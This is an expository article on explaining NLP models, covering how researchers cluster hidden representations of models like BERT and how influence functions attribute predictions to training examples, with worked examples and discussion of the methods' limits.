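# Explaining NLP Models by Clustering Their Hidden Representations and by Finding Their Most Influential Training Examples

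## What the two techniques are and what makes an explanation global

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that studies how programs can handle human language. Most current NLP systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. A large model has billions of weights, and reading them does not explain its behavior, so researchers look for indirect ways to find out what the model does and why.

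In clustering, a researcher collects the lists of numbers that a trained model computes internally for many pieces of text, groups similar lists, and looks for what the texts in each group have in common. Training data attribution scores each training text for how much it contributed to something the model does.

### One sentiment classifier, taken apart

Both techniques work on quantities that exist in any neural language model, and a small model is enough to show them. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) built a sentiment classifier, which labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. They took BERT, Google's 2018 language model, kept the first 8 of its 12 layers fixed, and trained the rest on 10,000 review sentences. The classifier correctly labelled 89.6% of 872 other sentences.

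Suppose such a classifier receives the sentence "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a running example in the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021). The program splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer of the network then turns these vectors into new ones that capture more of the context, as *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden representation. In the smaller version of BERT, each hidden representation has 768 numbers, and the word "drama" has 12 hidden representations in this sentence, one per layer. It would have 12 different ones in "spare me the drama". A final step uses the last layer's output to compute a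 probability for each label.

A training example is a sentence together with its correct label. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. In Madsen and colleagues' invented figures, the model gives the correct label for the suspense drama (negative) a probability of 0.18, so the loss is about 1.71. For "we never feel anything for these characters", it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, so the loss is about 0.05.

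Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Training computes the gradient on a few examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next few examples. The trained model retains the sum of these small steps, not the 10,000 sentences themselves. There is no record of which sentence caused which step, so attribution requires estimation.

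Clustering examines what distinctions the model draws, such as whether the vectors for praise of the acting lie apart from the vectors for praise of the plot. Training data attribution examines which data produced a behaviour, such as which of the 10,000 sentences pushed the classifier towards calling a suspense drama positive. Answering one question does not answer the other. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) compared two language models, XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa, after training both on identical data for the same task. Both models labelled the same input correctly, but the important word fell into a large, mixed cluster in XLM-RoBERTa, with many terms from finance and economics, and into a small cluster in RoBERTa that consisted mostly of units of measurement. The task data cannot account for that difference, although the models' earlier,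 general training might.

### Local and global explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a model classified a particular review as positive. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. Madsen and colleagues add a category in between, the class explanation, which covers one output label such as "negative". In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) distinguish local from global explanations by scope, with local explanations covering a single data point or its close surroundings and global ones covering the entire data distribution. The distinction is still used for large language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes local explanation as a method that takes a model *f* and an input *x* and returns a simpler function *g*, with a penalty on the complexity of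 *g*.

Clustering divides a large collection of hidden representations into groups, without needing a prediction to start from. Any new token from any text will lie closer to some groups than to others. The result describes a whole space of representations, so it is global by construction.

Even a global explanation has limits, because a clustering usually describes one layer at a time and covers only the vectors that went into it. Yu and colleagues excluded every word that occurred fewer than five times in their texts and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, because the clustering procedure cannot handle many more vectors. A clustering built this way may leave out rare words and rare uses of common ones.

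A global map can also be used for local explanation. Yu and colleagues treat each cluster as a latent concept, one unit of what the model encodes. Their method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), picks out the tokens that mattered most to a single prediction, assigns their hidden representations to clusters made beforehand from the training data, and shows the user those clusters. They call LACOAT a local method, which seems right because its output concerns one sentence, regardless of how much of the model was used to prepare it.

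Influence scores are harder to classify as global or local. An influence score relates a training example to a query, which is the prediction, text or behaviour that someone wants to trace to its sources. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query. Han and colleagues calculated the loss on one test sentence at a time, so each test sentence had its own ranking of the 10,000 training sentences. For this reason, Madsen and colleagues classify influential examples as local explanations, alongside highlighted words. Another survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), also lists example-based explanation as a local method.

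Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) disagree in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. They write that influential instances "are not limited to local explanations", because one can also extract the most influential instances for the model in general. Lyu and colleagues object to classifications that list "example-based", "local" and "global" as mutually exclusive kinds of explanation. "Example-based" describes what an explanation consists of, whereas "local" and "global" describe how much it covers, so an example-based explanation can be either. In their table, they label the family of methods that includes influence functions (the standard formula for estimating influence scores) as both local and global.

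Much of the disagreement arises because influence is estimated in two stages. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the calculation first finds how all the model's weights would shift if one training example counted for slightly more, which doesn't depend on any query. It then converts that shift into a change in the loss on some test input. Poché and colleagues define influential instances by their impact on the model's state, which is the shift in the weights. Madsen and colleagues define them around a specific input, which brings in the loss. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use both senses in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They introduce data attribution as the study of how training data shape overall behaviour, then define its score for the output on one test input.

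A shift in all of a model's weights is global, but people can't interpret it without relating it to some behaviour of the model. Madsen and colleagues' classification of the technique as local therefore better describes what most users get. The score becomes global when someone combines it over many queries, or when the query is already a general behaviour, such as the average loss on all negative reviews. Averaging can hide influence, because a training example that helps one prediction and hurts another may have an average score near zero.

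### What highlighted words leave out

The most familiar explanation of a text classifier is a saliency map, a copy of the input with the important words highlighted. Han and colleagues produce theirs by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's initial vector and multiplying it by that vector. The sign of the product shows whether the word counts for or against the prediction, and its size shows how strongly. For the review "This movie is great. I love it.", Lyu and colleagues would expect "great" and "love" to stand out.

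Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things an output can be attributed to: features of the input, training data, and internal components of the model. Highlighting concerns only the input. The mathematical tools for the three overlap heavily (gradients are used for all of them), and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

Highlighting therefore doesn't show which distinction the model drew. Yu and colleagues give the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. A highlight looks the same in each case, but the hidden representation differs, and the cluster it falls into can indicate which use of the word the model has picked up. Highlighting also doesn't show where the model's treatment of the word came from. Han and colleagues object that saliency maps may reveal which inputs mattered but not why. Adding up the highlights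 from thousands of reviews would only produce a list of words that often matter, without showing how the model interprets them or what data led it to do so.

Han and colleagues tested whether highlights could stand in for influence scores. They deleted one token from a test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the top 0.1% of training examples stayed on the list. For sentiment, the result was what one would hope. Deleting the token that most supported the prediction left 65.2% of the list in place, against 84.2% for a token of middling importance. They repeated the test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There, deleting the token that counted most *against* the prediction changed the list most, leaving 33.0% of it in place, compared with 46.0% for the most supportive token. The samples were small, with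 50 sentences for sentiment and 30 sentence pairs for inference. But the contrast seems plausible, because one word often settles the tone of a review, while inference depends on how several words fit together.

### Two tests for an explanation

NLP researchers use the term plausibility for whether an explanation makes sense to people, and faithfulness for whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts when someone changes something. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an interpretation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the interpretation is unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues make much the same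 distinction with the terms "human-grounded" and "functionally-grounded".

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. An explanation that presented people's own reasons for a judgement as the model's would be entirely plausible and have nothing to do with the model.

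Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions by users prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful in every case, since any explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

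Clusters are easy to test for plausibility. Yu and colleagues had four annotators look at explanations for 50 test inputs, and the majority view was that the clusters were relevant and helped them understand the prediction. This is evidence about how readers respond to the clusters, but a cluster can be real and aptly named and still play no part in a prediction. As Lyu and colleagues put it, "what is known" does not imply "what is used". They cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words although neither was relevant to the task. Researchers can't predict a model's behaviour from a clustering alone. They have to add a hypothesis, typically that altering the hidden representation in a particular way will change the output, and then test it by making that change.

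An influence score is a prediction of how the loss on a query will change if a training example is removed and the model is retrained. Han and colleagues call influence functions "in a sense inherently 'faithful'", a type of claim that Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting without a test. Han and colleagues did run a test. For each test sentence, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores and retrained the sentiment classifier. Its confidence in its original prediction fell by 6.00% on average, compared with 1.67% when they removed a random 10%. Removing the 10% with the most negative scores should have raised confidence, but the change was only 0.17%, well within the spread between runs. Lyu and colleagues describe the experiment as a qualitative sanity check without a baseline. That is a little harsh, since it included a comparison with random removal,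 though not with another method of choosing examples. The positive scores clearly carried some information about the effect of retraining. But each removal took out 1,000 sentences together, so the experiment cannot show whether the score of any single sentence was right.

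## How hidden representations are grouped into clusters

Researchers were clustering hidden representations three decades before BERT. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) presented NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. The version they analysed takes in seven letters at a time and computes the sound of the middle one through a layer of 80 hidden units, so each letter in its context has a hidden representation of 80 numbers. They suspected that the network had organised these representations around letter-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as in "city". For each pair, they averaged the hidden representations of all its occurrences in the training words. They then arranged the resulting 79 vectors in a tree by joining the closest ones first.

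The main split in the tree separated consonants from vowels. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped largely by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees differed only in details. They also could not find single hidden units that served the same function in different networks. At least in a network this small, the groups were more stable than the individual units.

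*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) applied the same idea to words. A program generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and a network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word. The input codes for the words carried no information about grammar or meaning. Elman averaged each word's hidden representations over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree had one branch for verbs and one for nouns, and the noun branch divided into animate and inanimate things.

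In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with the objection that the average representations of words in the same category could look alike even if the network had learned nothing. In this kind of network, the hidden representation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of word. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual representations, and no occurrence of any word fell into another word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging, though running the same analysis on an untrained network would have been a more direct control. In another test, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, which shows how strongly context alone can affect a word's position.

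In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) applied the technique to networks of the same design, trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden layer carried information about a string's whole path through the grammar when that information helped to predict the next symbol.

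### From sentences to vectors

Like Elman's second analysis, the current procedure clusters individual occurrences of words, but it works with much larger models. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) picked 250,000 sentences at random, about 5 million tokens, from a 359-million-token collection of 2018 news text. They ran the sentences through the 12-layer version of BERT and saved each word's vector before the first layer and at every layer.

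When BERT's tokenizer split a word into fragments, the researchers averaged the fragments' vectors to get one vector for the word. If "unfulfilling" splits into three fragments, each of the 768 numbers in its vector is the mean of the corresponding numbers in the three fragments' vectors. As a result, a word cut into short fragments may end up close to unrelated words that contain the same fragments. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found many clusters of words with shared letter strings in lower layers, which they attribute to this splitting. The effect was strongest in multilingual models, whose tokenizers cut words into smaller pieces.

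To cut down the 5 million vectors, Dalvi and colleagues discarded words that occurred only once, words with a frequency above ten, and closed-class words (small, fixed sets such as articles and prepositions). That left about 210,000 occurrences, or about 4% of the original text. Taken literally, the rule keeps only words that occur between two and ten times in 5 million tokens, which excludes most everyday vocabulary. Sajjad and colleagues, the same six researchers, later did nearly the opposite by dropping words with fewer than ten occurrences and keeping at most ten occurrences of each remaining word. This gave them 25,000 words in ten contexts each.

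They also tried a sample of words that occurred two to ten times. The broad differences between layers stayed much the same, but proper nouns made up a large part of this sample, because rare words in news text are very often names. A finding that a model has many clusters of names may therefore result from the frequency filter.

Both teams clustered the representations from every layer, and found more spelling-based groups in the lower layers and more grammatical ones in the higher layers. Dalvi and colleagues paid for human annotation of only the last layer because annotation is expensive. This choice may have affected their results, since Sajjad and colleagues think that the specific task a model was trained on influences its last layers.

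### Merging by Ward's criterion

Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. For single vectors "closest" is clear enough once someone has chosen a distance, and both of these studies use squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. For groups there are several possible rules. NETtalk's authors used complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two members that are farthest apart. Dalvi and colleagues use Ward's criterion, which merges the two groups whose union adds the least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the mean of their group. For two groups A and B, with |A| and |B| members, the amount added is

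cost(A, B) = |A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the means of A and B)²

The simplest case, merging two single vectors at distance *d*, shows where the formula comes from. Each vector lies *d*/2 from their mean, so the merge adds 2 × (*d*/2)² = *d*²/2. The formula gives the same result, since 1 × 1 / (1 + 1) is one half.

For example, five points in two dimensions might be a (0, 0), b (0, 1), c (4, 0), d (4, 1) and e (10, 0). The first two merges are a with b and c with d, because each adds only 0.5 to the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster means. The means of these two pairs lie 4 apart, and the fraction for two pairs is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, so joining them adds 1 × 4² = 16. Joining c and d to e instead would add about 24.2, so the two pairs merge next. The last merge brings in e and adds 51.4. A researcher who wants three clusters stops after the second merge, with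 {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}, and one who wants two clusters stops after the third.

Memory limits how many vectors can be clustered this way. A standard program first computes the distance between every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs. At eight bytes each, the distances take up 160 gigabytes, and a program may need further copies while it works. Dalvi and colleagues put the total at about 400 gigabytes. The vectors themselves need only about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Because twice as many vectors form four times as many pairs, clustering all 5 million tokens this way would need something like 250,000 gigabytes.

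Sajjad and colleagues considered shortening the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, but decided against it because it might lose information. PCA would probably have saved little memory anyway, because the number of pairwise distances to store would stay the same. Since the formula requires only the size and mean of each group, a program could save memory by recomputing distances as needed instead of storing them all, but it would take longer to run.

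### K-means and the sizes of clusters

K-means avoids the list of pairs altogether. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The quantity it lowers, often called the distortion, is

J = the sum, over all vectors, of (distance from the vector to the centre of its cluster)²

Ward's criterion also uses J, choosing merges by how little they raise it, but the two methods search differently. With 200,000 vectors and 1,000 centres, one round of K-means computes 200 million distances, a hundredth of the number of pairs of vectors, and can discard each distance after use. K-means can also move a vector from one cluster to another, whereas hierarchical clustering never undoes a merge.

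The result of K-means depends on the starting centres. Neither step can raise J, so the procedure always converges, but not always to the lowest possible J. With K = 2, the five points can settle into {a, b, c, d} and {e}, where J is 17, or into {a, b} and {c, d, e}, where J is about 25.2. Both divisions are stable because every point is already closest to its own cluster's centre. The usual remedy is to run K-means from several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the lowest J.

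A second problem, which is harder to avoid, is that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, because every occurrence adds to J. Suppose that a frequent word has 1,000 occurrences spread evenly along a line of length 1, and that two rare words have five occurrences each, with their means 3 apart. Splitting the frequent word's occurrences into two halves lowers J by 62.5, while merging the two rare words raises it by 22.5. With K fixed, the clustering that splits the frequent word and merges the rare ones therefore has a lower J, although the rare words are three times as far apart as the two ends of the frequent word's line.

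Ward's criterion has a related bias. The fraction in its formula is one half for two single vectors and 50 for two clusters of 100 vectors each. If the distance between the means is the same, the formula gives a value 100 times as large for merging the large clusters, so the method absorbs small groups early and keeps large ones apart.

Word frequencies are very unequal. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) measured how poorly K-means handles this imbalance in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, using speech rather than text. They cut 4.5 hours of English recordings at the true word boundaries, computed one vector per spoken word with a speech model called WavLM, and used several methods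 to group the vectors into 8,372 clusters, the true number of distinct words.

K-means grouped speech vectors into clusters of nearly uniform size. The clusters were fairly pure, scoring 88% for how similar their members sounded, but K-means scored only 26% for keeping occurrences of the same word together. Hierarchical clustering with average linkage, which merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, scored 53% on that second measure. These scores won't transfer to BERT, because its vectors differ from speech vectors, but the bias toward uniform cluster sizes should still appear, because it comes from the quantity that K-means minimises.

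The filters used for text reduce the problem. Sajjad and colleagues keep ten occurrences of every word, so a common word counts no more than a rare one. But this cap does not equalise the number of different words in each group. There are twelve months and many thousands of surnames, so any method that favours clusters of equal size will tend to divide the surnames more finely than their meaning warrants.

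Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, reduce the influence of frequency differently, by clustering twice. They first cluster the occurrences of each word separately, which might divide "trial" into the court case and the test of skill. Then they average each of these small clusters and cluster the averages across all words, so that the second sense of "trial" can join "test". Each small cluster counts as one vector in the second stage, however many occurrences it contains. On a set of 1,560 nouns, using both stages worked better than using either alone.

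Two-stage clustering also saves memory. The nouns had 52,997 occurrences in total, which form about 1.4 billion pairs. If each noun had the average of 34 occurrences, the first stage would need fewer than a million pairs. The weakness is that the second stage can't separate two senses that the first stage put in the same cluster, though it can merge clusters that the first stage wrongly split.

### Choosing the number of clusters

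Neither method determines K. To help choose it, researchers often use the elbow method, plotting J against K and looking for the point where the curve stops falling steeply. In the five-point example, Ward's merges give J = 68.4 for one cluster, 17 for two, 1 for three, 0.5 for four and 0 for five, so the bend is at three. The silhouette method compares each vector's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the researcher picks the K with the greatest contrast.

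Sajjad and colleagues tried both the elbow method and the silhouette score, but neither gave a usable K. The elbow curve had no bend, and J kept falling as K rose, even when many clusters held fewer than five words. The silhouette score was best at K = 10, which is far too coarse for the clusters to count as concepts. So they tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 as a compromise. Dalvi and colleagues had already chosen 1,000 while trying to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and large numbers of clusters with fewer than five distinct words. With 210,000 occurrences, K = 1,000 gives an average of 210 per cluster.

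These criteria concern how convenient the result is for a human reader, and there is no reason to think that BERT contains 1,000 concepts in any stronger sense. A larger K can also make the clusters look better than they are, because small clusters easily match ready-made labels. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great", which counts as a perfect match for "adjective". A clustering full of such pairs would score very well but reveal little.

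They repeated their main analysis with 600 clusters, and the trends across layers largely held. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on the number of clusters, K, but individual clusters still may. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' clustering puts decimal numbers used for percentages and those used for sums of money in two neighbouring clusters. At some smaller K these would be one cluster, and a reader would conclude that the model treats them alike. Hierarchical clustering makes this easier to check, because someone who saves the whole tree can inspect other values of K without clustering again.

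Applying a clustering to new vectors requires a rule for assigning them to clusters. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each vector to the cluster with the nearest mean, but found this inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. They switched to logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for every coordinate and outputs a probability for each cluster. Its precision on held-out data was 75%. To raise it, they accepted only assignments with a probability of at least 0.97.

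Irregular shapes are difficult for Ward's criterion, which measures everything from the mean and works best when clusters are compact and round. A second cause may be that a vector stays in the cluster it joined early, even if it ends up closer to another cluster's mean as its own cluster grows. In that case the nearest-mean rule would fail even on some of the vectors used to build the clusters. K-means doesn't have this problem, because it stops only when every vector belongs to its nearest centre.

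### When a few dimensions dominate the distance

Every step so far uses squared Euclidean distance, which depends on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose the second coordinate of the five points were ten times as large, so that b is (0, 10) and d is (4, 10). Then a is closer to c than to b, and the first merges are a with c and b with d, each adding 8 to the total squared distance between points and their cluster means. If the first coordinate reflected a word's meaning and the second its position in the sentence, this rescaling would change the clusters from grouping words by meaning to grouping them by position.

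Having 768 coordinates in a vector limits the influence of each one, but a coordinate that varies much more than the others can still account for a large share of the distance. If one coordinate varies 20 times as much as each of the others, its squared differences are 400 times as large on average, and it alone accounts for about 34% of the total squared distance. Two such coordinates would account for about 51%.

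Transformers such as BERT produce very uneven vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel reported that one to three coordinates often dominate standard measures of similarity between representations, and that these are not the coordinates that matter most to the model's behaviour. Ethayarajh had found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai and colleagues traced much of this crowding to separate clusters, within which the vectors spread out more evenly.

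Not all of this affects Ward's method. The narrow cone is mainly a problem for cosine similarity, which compares the angles of vectors as seen from the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of both raises the cosine to 0.995 but leaves the squared distance between them at 2, because an offset that all vectors share cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another. Large differences in variation do not cancel, so they still affect Ward's method, whether they lie along one coordinate or along a direction that mixes many of them.

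The common remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting the mean from each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this simple step corrected for the dominant coordinates in their similarity measures. The five points show what it does to a clustering:

| Merge | Original coordinates | Second coordinate × 10 | Standardised |
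|---|---|---|---|
| First | a + b, cost 0.5 | a + c, cost 8 | a + c, cost 0.60 |
| Second | c + d, cost 0.5 | b + d, cost 8 | b + d, cost 0.60 |
| Third | ab + cd, cost 16 | ac + e, cost 42.7 | ac + e, cost 3.17 |
| Fourth | abcd + e, cost 51.4 | ace + bd, cost 128.5 | ace + bd, cost 5.63 |

The standardised column is the same for the original and the stretched points, so the arbitrary factor of ten no longer matters. But standardising has not brought back the original clusters, because it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same total weight as one that varies a lot. This is an improvement if the small variation was meaningful, but it amplifies the variation even if it was noise. Standardising also works on one coordinate at a time, so it does not remove a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates.

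Sajjad and colleagues rejected PCA because they wanted to stay true to the model's original space, and the same argument would apply to rescaling the vectors. The argument is weaker than it seems, because the next layer of the network doesn't use raw distances either. It multiplies each coordinate by learned weights, so a large coordinate with small weights may have little effect on the output. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that taking principal components into account might make the analysis more controlled, but leave this to future work. In speech research, Slabbert and colleagues rescale before clustering. They standardise WavLM's output, reduce it to 350 dimensions with PCA, then centre the averaged vectors and scale them to equal length. For text models, a sensible check is to cluster both the raw and the standardised vectors and to be wary of any latent concept that appears in only one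 of the two clusterings.

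## How clusters are named and what they have been found to contain

A clustering program returns unnamed lists of word occurrences, so somebody has to work out what the members of each list have in common. Dalvi and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words connected by some linguistic relation. For example, the words might all begin with "anti" or all be names of ice-hockey teams. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) still uses much the same definition. By this definition, a cluster counts as a concept only if people recognise the relation, although Dalvi and colleagues accept that BERT may have learned relations that people can't see.

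### Human annotation

Dalvi and colleagues picked 279 of their 1,000 last-layer BERT clusters at random and gave them to three annotators. An annotator saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences that the words came from. The task was to say whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, to label it. Where the merge tree had a neighbouring cluster, the annotator also had to say whether the two would make sense as one group. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptX*, describe a website for this kind of work, which adds a web search and automatically suggested labels. (They also say that six linguists annotated the BERT clusters, not three.)

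In the final judgments, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) were meaningful, as were 142 of 187 neighbouring pairs. The annotators used 174 different labels, of which 152 were about meaning, 11 about spelling, 10 about word form and only one about sentence structure. The instructions told annotators to look for meaning first, then for syntax, and only then for anything else, so these counts don't show that BERT's last layer is mostly about meaning.

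The agreement score also needs some care. Fleiss' kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Dalvi and colleagues report 0.61 for the question of whether a cluster is meaningful, which is conventionally "substantial". Observed agreement was 91.7%, but when almost every answer is "yes", chance alone produces about 79%. More importantly, the 0.61 compares each annotator with the final answer, which depended on the annotators' own answers, and not with the other annotators. If everyone answered yes or no and the final answer was always the majority's, then one annotator dissented on about a quarter of the clusters. Any two annotators would have agreed on about 83% of them, for a kappa of only about 0.2.

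Some clusters are finer than grammatical categories. The two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers mentioned earlier separate percentages, as in "9.6%", from sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". A part-of-speech tagger would label both as cardinal numbers, so a researcher who worked only with part-of-speech tags would miss the distinction. The two uses of "9.6" fall into different clusters because a word's hidden representation depends on the words around it.

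Another cluster contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues label it feminine roles and conclude that BERT learned from its training data to associate these jobs with women. One of their examples from the cluster is "housekeeping" in a sentence about welfare staff whose "good housekeeping" uncovered a benefits error, though nothing in the sentence indicates anyone's sex. BERT may well have this bias, but the listed words would also fit the name "people who look after a home". Checking which clusters contain the occurrences of "butler" and "grandfather" would help to decide between the two names.

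This is a general weakness of human annotation. Annotators saw what was in each cluster, but nobody checked what its name implied should be outside it. The more obvious weakness is that human annotation is expensive. Dalvi and colleagues did extend their result by using the classifier described earlier to assign words from 2 million further sentences to the annotated clusters. The resulting dataset, BERT ConceptNet, has 997,195 occurrences, labelled by the classifier rather than by people.

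### Matching clusters to known categories

The less laborious alternative is to tag every word automatically and count how many words in a cluster share a tag. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a match when 90% of its tokens had the same tag. Of the 1,000 last-layer clusters, 30% matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other set of categories matched more than about 10%. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, such as a single tag for all verbs, raised the part-of-speech share to 50%.

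Sajjad and colleagues turned this into a framework, also called ConceptX, and applied it to every layer of seven models. Their categories included shared letter strings, parts of speech, phrase types, and the word groups of two dictionaries, WordNet (sorted by meaning) and LIWC (sorted by psychological theme). The table shows the share of clusters that matched any category, followed by the share that matched a part of speech.

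| Model | Any category | Any category, with broad tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, broad tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT (cased) | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT (uncased) | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

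These models date from 2018 to 2020, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. They didn't measure quality even then, since XLNet did better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks while matching fewer categories. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the two multilingual models score highest because training on many languages forces a model to learn more about grammar. The part-of-speech columns partly support this, but the multilingual models' tokenizers also produce far more letter-string clusters, which count as matches too.

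A cluster matches a human category if the number of words they share, divided by a total, is at least 0.9. In the BERT study's wording, the total is the size of the cluster, but in the formula that Sajjad and colleagues print, it is *J*, the number of words in the human category. The choice of total changes what a match means. If the texts contain 3,000 different adjectives, the two-word cluster of "good" and "great" from the earlier example scores 2/2 = 100% for "adjective" when divided by cluster size and 2/3,000 = 0.07% when divided by category size. A cluster of 1,000 assorted words that includes all twelve months scores 1.2% for "month" by the first method and 100% by the second.

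Sajjad and colleagues almost certainly divided by the size of the cluster. In their appendix, they count that two-word cluster as a match because more than 90% of its words are adjectives. The table also supports this reading, since merging tags tripled the part-of-speech matches for cased BERT, from 13% to 42%. Dividing by cluster size would explain the increase, because a cluster of mixed verb forms fails on every narrow tag but passes on the broad one. Under the printed formula, merging the verb tags would hardly ever add a match, because a cluster that held 90% of all verbs would nearly always hold 90% of some particular verb form as well.

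The percentages therefore measure how pure the clusters are, not how much of English grammar they capture, and the two can differ greatly. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) measured both in models trained on program code, using a formula that explicitly divides by the size of the cluster. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of 350 clusters matched a syntactic tag, but they matched only 36 different tags, half of those available.

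In the shift from spelling to grammar described earlier, grammatical clusters peaked around layers 8 to 10 of 12. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, varied much less across layers. Matches with WordNet and LIWC declined towards the top layers, partly because of the method. These dictionaries put a word in the same groups whatever sentence it appears in, so a layer that separates a word's uses will match them less well.

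Automatic matching can only find categories that are already on the list, and a match may not capture the main thing the words in a cluster have in common. More than 98% of the clusters that matched "capitalised" were groups of named people, places or organisations. Many clusters without a match were mixtures. Yu and colleagues describe one that combines country names with the related adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish". The words are clearly related, but no single part of speech covers them all.

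### Labels written by a language model

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, built the clusters as before but had ChatGPT label them, because reliance on tagged texts and human annotators limits both how much researchers can label and what they can find. They judged ChatGPT's labels accurate and richer in meaning than the human ones, and released 39,000 labelled clusters, compared with the 279 that people had annotated by hand in the BERT study.

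In their early prompts, Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the tokens in a cluster without the lines of code around them, and it labelled "<" an opening bracket where the symbol restricted a data type. They then added worked examples and clarifications to the prompt. They also started with 1,724 different labels, which they reduced to 43 by hand.

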